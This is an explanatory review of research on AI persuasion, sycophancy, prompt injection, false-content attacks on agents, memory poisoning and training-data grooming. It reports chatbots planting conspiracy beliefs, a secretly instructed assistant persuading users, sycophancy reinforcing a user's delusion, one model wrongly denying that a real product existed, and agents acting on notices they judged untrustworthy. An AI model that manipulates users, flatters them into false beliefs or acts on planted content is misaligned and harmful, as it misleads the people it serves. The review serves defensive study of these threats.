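The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The limit held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, and these ratings fell by nearly twice as much as those for enjoyment or feeling understood. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it's unclear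 which of them mattered. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

Bayes' rule suggests how a chatbot could mislead someone by making many claims. Suppose a listener starts out 50% confident that the chatbot is right. She treats the claims as independent, and each as 5% more likely to come up if the chatbot is right than if it is wrong. Then 12 claims raise her confidence to 64%, and 37 raise it to 86%. But if the chatbot can find 37 supporting claims for either side, the list is almost no evidence that it is right. She should ask how likely the chatbot was to produce such a list if it were wrong.

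People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

A change of attitude may not lead to action, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI's advantage over human persuaders extended to donations. They offered participants a £1 bonus and asked an AI model or a professional canvasser to persuade them to give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

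Neither effect on giving was detectable four and a half months later. The effects on political attitudes lasted a little longer. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

### Removing conspiracy beliefs and planting them

Belief in conspiracy theories is a better test than support for a policy of whether chatbots make people more or less accurate, because most conspiracy theories are false. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen themselves by about 20% on average, and that the reduction was still there two months later. The chatbot replied to the particular evidence that each person found convincing, which a leaflet can't do.

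Chatbots can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points, so its safeguards made little difference. The study had no control group without a persuasive conversation, but earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups.

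Arguing for the truth did produce large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing in favour. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. When it did comply, it had 64% of the ordinary model's effect, mostly by arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Like the radon developer, it chose which facts to leave out. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would pass most of them.

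Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. Claude had the largest effect even though 41% of its claims were false, about half the rate of the other two. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore prevent much of this persuasion, but most of the models tested lacked the necessary safeguard.

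Planted beliefs were easy to correct. After a second conversation that revealed the deception and rebutted the false claims, participants in the first experiment ended 5.8 points below where they had started. This result seems to conflict with the continued influence effect, but the correction came within minutes, and a real attacker would not provide one.

The conversations also affected how people update their beliefs, by raising their trust in generative AI. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 points among people the chatbot had misled and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of a theory. People who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more in either direction, so a successful deception may make the next one slightly easier.

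### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Outside a laboratory, an attacker has to get people to talk about the subject on which it wants to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, a randomly chosen group received a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

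Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Another group used the unaltered assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

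In the hidden campaign, the assistant rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it do so, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage the subject. Rarity doesn't fully explain the campaign's small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the message was still only 0.068. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect had probably also faded before the final survey, since it was larger, at about 0.1, among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours.

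Users also rated the altered assistant as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it. A company whose assistant tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers.

The trial tested only secret instructions, but a company could also train its model to persuade. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and opinions of candidates seem harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

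### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most assume, and that propaganda and advertising usually fail. He draws on the theory of epistemic vigilance, which he developed with Dan Sperber and others. In this theory, people look for reasons to doubt a message as they take it in. They consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already know. Vigilance is the part of the update rule that determines how much weight to give a source.

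Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts that these defences work against people but doubts that they work against language models. A person who explains a hard subject fluently has usually studied it, and one who helps patiently has usually made an effort. But a model produces fluent, patient text whether or not the content is right. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't carry the information they would in a person.

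Suppose experts explain a subject fluently 90% of the time and bluffers 30% of the time. Fluency then has a likelihood ratio of three, and a listener who starts out 50% confident that a fluent speaker is an expert should become 75% confident. If a model is equally fluent when it is right and when it is wrong, the ratio is one and she should stay at 50%. If she still applies the ratio of three, she becomes overconfident, although nobody has deceived her. Maynard adds that a chatbot has no visible motive, so people don't become suspicious as they would with a salesman.

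The experiments only partly support this. People failed to notice false claims, and those who trusted AI were easier to persuade. But participants in Velez and colleagues' open conversation changed their minds even though they could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and rated it as far more biased than a chatbot discussing autumn, so the lack of an apparent motive can't be the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI in the contest with debaters lost its advantage, though it presumably still wrote fluently. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, but Costello and colleagues found that educated people and frequent users of AI were somewhat harder to persuade.

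Mercier can reasonably reply to the political experiments that someone who changes her mind after hearing three dozen relevant facts is responding to reasons, as a vigilant person should. The field trial also fits his view that mass persuasion usually fails. His account is less able to explain the planted conspiracy theories, because the reasons were often invented and listeners had no quick way to check them.

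Many people also resist persuasion, which average results don't show. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from a chatbot. Of the 84 people whose records they grouped, 44 barely changed their beliefs. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partly back. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, which would fit with people checking who is speaking. The sample is small, but it suggests that an attacker with a large audience would do better to find the persuadable half than to argue longer with everyone.

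### Delusions without an attacker

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief even if nobody intends it to. Developers train models partly on which answers users prefer, and users tend to prefer agreement. As a result, models learn to tell people what they want to hear, a behavior called sycophancy.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 2% chance that he has made a great discovery, and he asks a chatbot whether he is right. He treats a yes as twice as likely if the discovery is real than if it isn't. After ten separate yeses, he is 95% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the discovery was real, he should still think the chance is 2%.

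In August 2025, the *New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. He spent about 300 hours in three weeks discussing a mathematical idea with ChatGPT, and came to believe that it was a breakthrough with dangerous consequences. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing in the idea when he finally put it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true.

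A threat model for this case has no attacker and no goal. The asset is still the user's judgement, and the chatbot still has access to his inputs for hours a day. The user also brings up the subject himself, which removes the obstacle that made the hidden campaign on basic income fail.

The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis is weak. It consists mainly of press reports, clinical cases and chat logs, which can't show how often this happens or rule out that some people talk to a chatbot all night because they are already becoming ill. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of 800 million users, but the estimate includes everyone with these signs, whatever the cause. Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, so the causal question will probably remain hard to settle.

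The evidence is better for a milder effect. In experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that advice from a sycophantic model about a personal conflict made users more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. Users also rated the sycophantic answers more highly, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep their models sycophantic.

### How laws and laboratories define the threat

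Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Distorting people's behaviour can be the aim or just the effect.

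This test concerns decisions, so it doesn't cover a false belief that leads to no harmful act. The hidden campaign on basic income used a deceptive technique, but it would be hard to show that a slightly different opinion of a welfare policy was a significant harm. The harm from delusions can be severe, and the law doesn't require anyone to have intended it, but it is unclear whether sycophancy that emerges from training counts as a "purposefully" manipulative technique.

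The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also covers beliefs. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and it mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The word "strategic" fits a propaganda campaign much better than it fits Brooks's case.

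Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. None of the experiments above comes close to testing this, because their largest stake was a £1 bonus.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in April 2025. Its original framework, from December 2023, had made persuasion one of four tracked categories, and the company rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for it. The new version of the framework tracks only capabilities that could cause severe, measurable harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning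 and investigations of misuse.

The field trial gives some support to OpenAI's position, because its hidden campaign had little effect. So does the finding that most experimental effects fade. The contest with debaters supports DeepMind's position, because a model that out-argues every human in a study could matter a great deal when it is persuading a single official who has a decision to make. A threshold based on average attitude change across a population would miss this kind of influence.

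### Warnings and inoculation

The simplest defence is to warn people that a chatbot may try to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some participants saw a short notice before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. It explained that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice reduced the change in attitudes by 48%. Adding which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

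The warning changes the update rule by lowering the weight people give to the chatbot's claims. It didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. The researchers measured its effect only right after the conversation and didn't test it on a chatbot that was telling the truth. If the warning also halved the effect of a chatbot correcting a conspiracy theory, it would do harm as well as good.

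Prebunking gives people more than a warning. Its most common form is inoculation, which *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes as warning people of an attempt to mislead them and refuting it in advance. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the protection wears off in five experiments with 11,759 people. One group read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change before seeing a misleading petition. Another played *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation to learn how it works. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

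| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, once | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Text, repeated after 8 days | Not measured | Not measured | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game, once | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant |

Protection lasted longer in people who remembered more of the lesson. Reading the text twice clearly improved memory of it, although the difference between 0.48 and 0.28 could be chance. Short videos remained effective for a month.

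Recognising a manipulation technique in a test is easier than noticing it in ordinary life. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, found that 90-second inoculation videos helped people identify such techniques, including in a field study of 22,632 YouTube users. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, put one of the same videos into a simulated feed and told people to behave as they normally would. With real tweets in the feed, the video had essentially no effect on what people liked or shared. It reduced sharing, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when researchers had written every post to test that one technique.

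Inoculation could also make people doubt everything. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation improved people's judgement without making them generally distrustful, but notes that this evidence mainly concerns posts and articles. In a conversation, helpful and manipulative replies are mixed together.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people the persuasion strategies that recur in 214,646 fact-checked claims, and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. They then asked 749 Americans to rate true claims and false ones written by AI on a seven-point scale. The lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not significant. On unfamiliar subjects, the gap widened by 0.42 points, with a plausible range of 0.03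 to 0.80. Belief in true claims didn't fall. The lesson may therefore help most when people know little about a subject, which is also when a chatbot's invented facts are hardest to catch.

All these defences rely on people remembering a lesson at the right moment. Velez and colleagues suggest having outsiders audit the chatbots instead. Hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so an auditor who regularly asks the same questions could notice when the answers begin to lean one way. The auditor would have to ask about the right subject, in conversations long and varied enough to trigger the hidden instructions. In the field trial, only about one conversation in 30 mentioned basic income.

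## False web pages and planted memories in AI agents

A web page can mislead an AI agent without giving it any instruction. Suppose an agent is looking for a cheap flight and finds two websites that each offer a ticket for £100. One includes an instruction to ignore competitors, even if they are cheaper. The other falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses a similar pair of examples to distinguish two threats. The instruction to ignore competitors is a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in text to make an AI system that reads it obey. The refund promise contains a lie but no instruction, and Schlichtkrull calls it an attack by content.

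Filters against prompt injection look for commands in material that should contain only information, so they can catch the order but not the promise of a refund. Blocking all such promises would be a mistake, because a genuine refund would bring the price down to £10 and the agent should accept the offer. A false promise can work even if the agent doubts it. If an honest competitor charges £80, an agent that minimises the expected price will choose the dishonest seller once it thinks the refund is more than 22% likely to arrive.

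Schlichtkrull classifies attacks by whether they use instructions or data, and by whether the attacker addresses the model directly or leaves text for it to find.

| | Direct: the attacker writes to the model | Indirect: the model finds the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A user orders a chatbot to drop its rules | A recipe page tells the agent to send someone bitcoin |
| Data | A user wraps a forbidden request in a touching family story | A page offers free flights for life in return for a bitcoin payment |

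The forged credit reports that misled the purchasing agent belong in the bottom right-hand cell because they changed its inputs without giving it instructions. Some people already write lies meant only for machines. Schlichtkrull describes fake eBay listings for a scarce graphics card, with text that warns human buyers away. Schlichtkrull expects this "botbait" to spread because people may feel less guilty about cheating software than about cheating people.

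### Sixty scenarios and nineteen models

Schlichtkrull tested how readily models accept such lies in 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios and Schlichtkrull edited them by hand. In each one, a model helping a user with a task had found a misleading document and had to answer yes or no on whether to pass the information on. One document advertised investment returns of 8–12% a month, enough to turn $5,000 into more than $12,500 within a year.

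In other versions of the test, the model also received a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both. The table gives the share of documents that the 19 models passed on.

| What the model received | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 61.7% | 88% | 98.3% |
| With a fact-check | 3.3% | 39% | 76.7% |
| With a source warning | 0% | 15% | 50% |
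| With both | 0% | 5% | 31.7% |

How often models passed on false documents depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4, the least vulnerable model without protection, passed on none of the false health documents but all ten of the fake charities. Models probably know enough medicine to recognise a false cure, but an appeal for victims of last week's earthquake contradicts nothing they learned in training. Larger models did no better. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 passed on 78% of the documents and the largest 95%. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the larger Claude Opus 4, but by only two scenarios out of 60.

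The scenarios are invented, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fall for lies on the real web. The differences between the rows are more informative, since each model judged the same 60 documents every time. But the test included no true documents, so a model that refused to pass on anything would have scored a perfect 0%, and some of the zeros in the table may reflect indiscriminate caution. A yes also doesn't always mean that the model believed the document, since a model might pass on an advertisement with a warning.

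The fact-checks were also better than a real agent is likely to get, because Schlichtkrull wrote one for each scenario and all of them were correct. The best automated systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real-world claims. Suppose a checker is right about 65% of claims, whether they are true or false, and one in ten pages that an agent reads is false. When the checker flags a page as false, the chance that the page is false rises only from 10% to 17%. An agent that discarded every flagged page would lose 35% of the true pages.

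### Newer models and genuine offers

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models in a more realistic setting. The agents ran their own searches to recommend a product or service, and the researchers replaced one or three of the ten results with planted pages. The attack success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are much lower than Schlichtkrull's, but that doesn't necessarily mean newer models are more sceptical, because the agents always had at least seven other results to compare with the planted ones.

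Commands hidden in a page's code worked in 0.3% of attempts. False statements hidden in the same places worked in 2.4%, and pages that posed as respected institutions worked in 14%. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a similar gap in tests of stock-trading agents, which mostly used the older model GPT-4o-mini. Injected instructions changed the agent's trade 14% of the time, and fabricated news changed it 62% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that safety training mainly teaches models to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, and attacks that rely on false content don't contain any.

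Claude Sonnet 4.6 got its perfect score by flagging planted pages as possibly coordinated and answering from the remaining results. But in a separate test, it treated a genuine product as suspect. When Chen and colleagues asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program, it gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without planted pages, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a way to install add-ons existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten of these cases well. But when three planted pages praised an invented add-on, it recommended the add-on every time and supplied the command to install it.

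*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 196 false notices with a genuine one, adding controls that Schlichtkrull's test lacked. Five models rated how credible each notice was, on matters such as payments, passwords and schedules, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy. An agent's stated opinion of a document is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. However, some models may have acted despite their doubts because the user had asked them to.

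The rate of harmful actions was 15 percentage points higher on average when models were not asked for the rating. A test that asks a model what it believes can therefore make the model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

A warning about misinformation reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced its rate of legitimate actions from 89% to 48%. At these rates, if an agent handled 1,000 notices, 100 of them false, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and block 369 legitimate ones. It would be worthwhile only if acting on a false notice did about 17 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one, which may be true of bank transfers but not of meeting times.

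### Fact-checking as a defence

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check what they read using methods from automated fact-checking, which tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers. The agent first chooses which claims to check. The refund promise is worth checking because the choice of ticket depends on it, while a boast about legroom probably isn't. Checking everything would be too slow and expensive. An agent that read 200 pages with 20 claims each would have 4,000 claims to look up, each needing at least one search and another call to a model. An attacker who knows that the agent checks only some claims can try to make the crucial one look too minor to check.

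The agent then gathers evidence from elsewhere. Wang and Saxena argue that no defence that examines only the content can distinguish a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest from a genuine one with the same wording. Outside evidence can expose a fake, as when Emulex told Nasdaq that the press release was false. Schlichtkrull recommends searching existing fact-checks, because the same false claims recur, but these won't cover a charity that first appeared this morning. Attackers can also plant supporting evidence where a checker looks, or word their claims to exploit weaknesses in a popular checking system.

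Next, the agent investigates the source. For all 19 models in Schlichtkrull's experiment, source warnings did more than fact-checks to reduce the number of documents passed on. This may be partly because the label "source warning" is close to an instruction. A fraudster can evade a source check by impersonating someone reputable, or by dealing honestly until trusted and then cheating. An automated judge of sources may also inherit human prejudices. Schlichtkrull cites research in which journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women.

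The agent then needs a rule for deciding whether to believe the claim when it finds no evidence or the evidence conflicts. If it can't confirm the refund, for example, it could treat the ticket as costing the full £100. Rereading its own answer is a weak substitute for outside evidence. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, models that had been successfully attacked gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model gave those answers 0.30.

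Finally, the agent explains its decision to the user, who may notice a mistake. Schlichtkrull cites research that found explanations make people less likely to accept an AI system's decisions uncritically, as long as the explanations are easy to understand.

Telling a model to check what it reads helps, but not enough. Chen and colleagues gave three models a short instruction to scrutinise sources, cross-check claims and look for signs of injected text. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

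### Attacks on belief and attacks on action

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes six categories of content designed to exploit visiting agents, classified by the part of the agent each one targets. For a threat model of belief, it also helps to separate traps that work by making the agent believe something false from traps that don't. The refund promise depends on a false belief, so it fails if the agent knows the truth, but a hidden command to send away a private file can succeed even if everything the agent believes is accurate.

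| Category | Target | Example | Belief or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | A command in a page's code that people can't see | Mainly action |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | A page that keeps calling a product the industry standard | Mainly belief |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False records in a collection of documents that the agent searches | Mainly belief |
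| Behavioural control | Action | An email that gets the agent to leak private data | Action |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A fake financial report that sets off mass selling | Either |
| Human in the loop | The person who supervises the agent | A misleading technical summary that the person approves | The person's belief |

Some traps don't fit this division neatly. Semantic manipulation includes disguising a malicious order as a security exercise so that a second model, which checks the agent's work, lets it through. This is an attack on action that works by giving the checker a false belief. Cognitive-state traps include tampering with the examples or rewards an agent learns from during use. This is an attack on the update rule because it changes how the agent responds to later evidence.

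The evidence for the six categories is uneven. The paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as more theoretical, and one systemic trap, which splits a malicious message among several agents, as more hypothetical at present. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, writing that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*.

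The two kinds of attack call for different defences. Preventing an agent from making payments stops a hidden command to pay someone, but the agent can still tell its user that a fake charity is genuine. In the model that Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) propose in *SoK*, a belief leads to an intention, the system checks whether the agent has permission, and the agent then acts. Each belief has a label recording its source. The agent may treat a belief as trustworthy only if the evidence is strong and the system has verified the source. Beliefs that fail this test must not lead to high-risk actions.

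Under this rule, the agent could mention the refund offer to its user but couldn't pay for the ticket because of it. The system doesn't have to know whether the promise is true. The rule disadvantages honest newcomers, such as a real airline that the system has never dealt with. It also depends on which actions count as high-risk. Passing on information can be harmful too, because a user who trusts the agent may then send money to the fake charity personally.

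### How a planted memory becomes a prior

A false document can also influence an agent long after the agent reads it. Many agents search a retrieval store, a collection of documents such as a company's internal wiki. Some also keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions. Attackers can plant false material in either. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which a handful of documents in a large retrieval store reliably changed an AI system's answers to chosen questions. A store's size gives limited protection because the system reads only the few documents that best match each question.

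Suppose the purchasing agent reads a false web page on Monday and gives it the same weight as an honest credit report, a likelihood ratio of four. Its confidence that the supplier is insolvent rises from 20% to 50%, and it saves a note of the new figure. On Tuesday, a new session begins without the page and takes the 50% from the note as its prior. If the agent reads the same page again, it counts the lie twice and becomes 80% confident, and a third reading raises that to 94%.

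A better note would have recorded the page's address and the weight the agent gave it. The agent could then have recognised the page on Tuesday and ignored the repeat. If it later learned that the page was false, it could divide the odds by four and return to 20%. From the final figure alone, the agent can't work out how much of its confidence came from the false page.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether a document could plant a false memory about the user in an AI assistant, such as a preference for a particular brand. The attack works only if the assistant saves the memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. Their documents contained instructions designed to make the assistant save the memory, so this first step is a prompt injection. But the saved memory may be an ordinary statement about the user, which a later search for hidden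 commands would probably miss.

The success rate for saving the memory reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories intended to change how it used its tools. Once an assistant had retrieved a planted memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. When all three stages were combined, with a separate program managing the memory, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41–74% of conversational tests.

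One exposure can do more damage to an agent with a memory because it can affect many later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents a user's wishes about where to forward invoices. An agent without a memory may leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the false preference may leak all later ones. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks, inserting malicious text into the result of one tool call in each sequence. All five systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

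Yang and colleagues also distinguish two ways the false information survives. The agent may keep retrieving the original entry, or it may act on that entry and record the result as a new one. In the second case, an administrator who deletes only the original entry leaves the new ones in place.

A longer history weakens the effect of a planted memory but doesn't eliminate it. In tests described in *MemPoison* (2026), increasing the number of background records from 50 to 500 reduced the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, but the rate was still 39–44%. The agent retrieved only three memories at a time, and only about a tenth of the background records concerned the same area as the planted one, so most of the added records probably did little to displace it.

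Companies have already tried to plant memories in customers' assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported that some websites have "Summarize with AI" buttons that secretly add an instruction to the user's request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. They came from links that appeared in email traffic over 60 days, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft*. These figures count attempts, not how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations.

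A planted memory that a company is trustworthy gives an assistant a false belief and also changes how it updates its other beliefs, because it will give more weight to everything the company tells it. Suppose the assistant starts out 50% confident that a product suits the user and reads three favourable claims from the maker. If it gives each claim a likelihood ratio of 1.2, its confidence rises to 63%. If the planted memory raises the ratio to 3, its confidence rises to 96%. The user would see only a recommendation, and deleting the three claims would not stop the assistant from trusting the company's claims about its next product just as much.

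Developers can check information when the agent saves it, retrieves it, or is about to act on it. Checks during the conversation may come too early, because some systems use a separate program to write the memories afterwards. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced memory planting, but worked unreliably across models and against attackers who adapted to them.

Shi and colleagues' labels could help, since a claim from an unverified page would remain untrusted however long ago the agent saved it. But the copying that Yang and colleagues observed complicates this, because when an agent acts on a planted note and records what it did, the new note appears to come from the agent's own experience. Every note that the agent derives from the original therefore needs to keep its label.

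## False beliefs put into language models through training data

A web page that makes false claims can influence a language model if the page is in the model's training data. The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. According to traffic data cited by The Decoder, one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

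A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and did neither in 18%. Meduza (2025) reported that Pravda's articles had got into the chatbots' training data. These figures can't confirm that, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and may repeat a false story from a page they have just found.

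### Training data or search results

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots repeat Pravda's claims because their searches run into data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. If someone asks about an obscure claim, a search may find only Pravda's pages. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

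In April 2025, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions from two countries, repeating each question four times per country. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers with such links, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to questions the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda's stories. No answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims linked to a Pravda site. Four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim, and about ten more presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports".

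These results fit the data-void explanation but don't rule out grooming. Links show what a chatbot found by searching, not what its model learned in training. Both explanations also predict false answers on obscure subjects, where planted training text would meet the least contradiction. The two can occur together, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. Asking each question twice, once with web search on and once with it off, would be a better test. The 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, so they are weak evidence about how chatbots would answer others.

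The dispute matters because search results are evidence that a chatbot weighs against its prior, while training data shape the prior itself. Suppose a chatbot ought to be 5% confident in a false story about a laboratory in Armenia. In one case, it starts at 5%, but a search returns three Pravda pages, and it treats each as four times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. Its confidence rises to 77%. In the other case, planted training data have already raised its prior to 77% and it finds no pages, so users would get the same answer as in the first case.

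If the developer then blocks Pravda's sites from search, the probability that the first chatbot gives the story falls back to 5%, while the second chatbot's stays at 77%. If a search then finds a reliable article that is ten times as likely to appear if the story is false as if it is true, the first chatbot's probability falls to 0.5%, but the second's falls only to 25%.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

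Researchers ran several larger audits in 2026, with very different results. In July the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions (described in InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). In October GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In December Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) covered 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models.

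| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, mostly narrow ones | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested claims in data voids | 70% and 71% |
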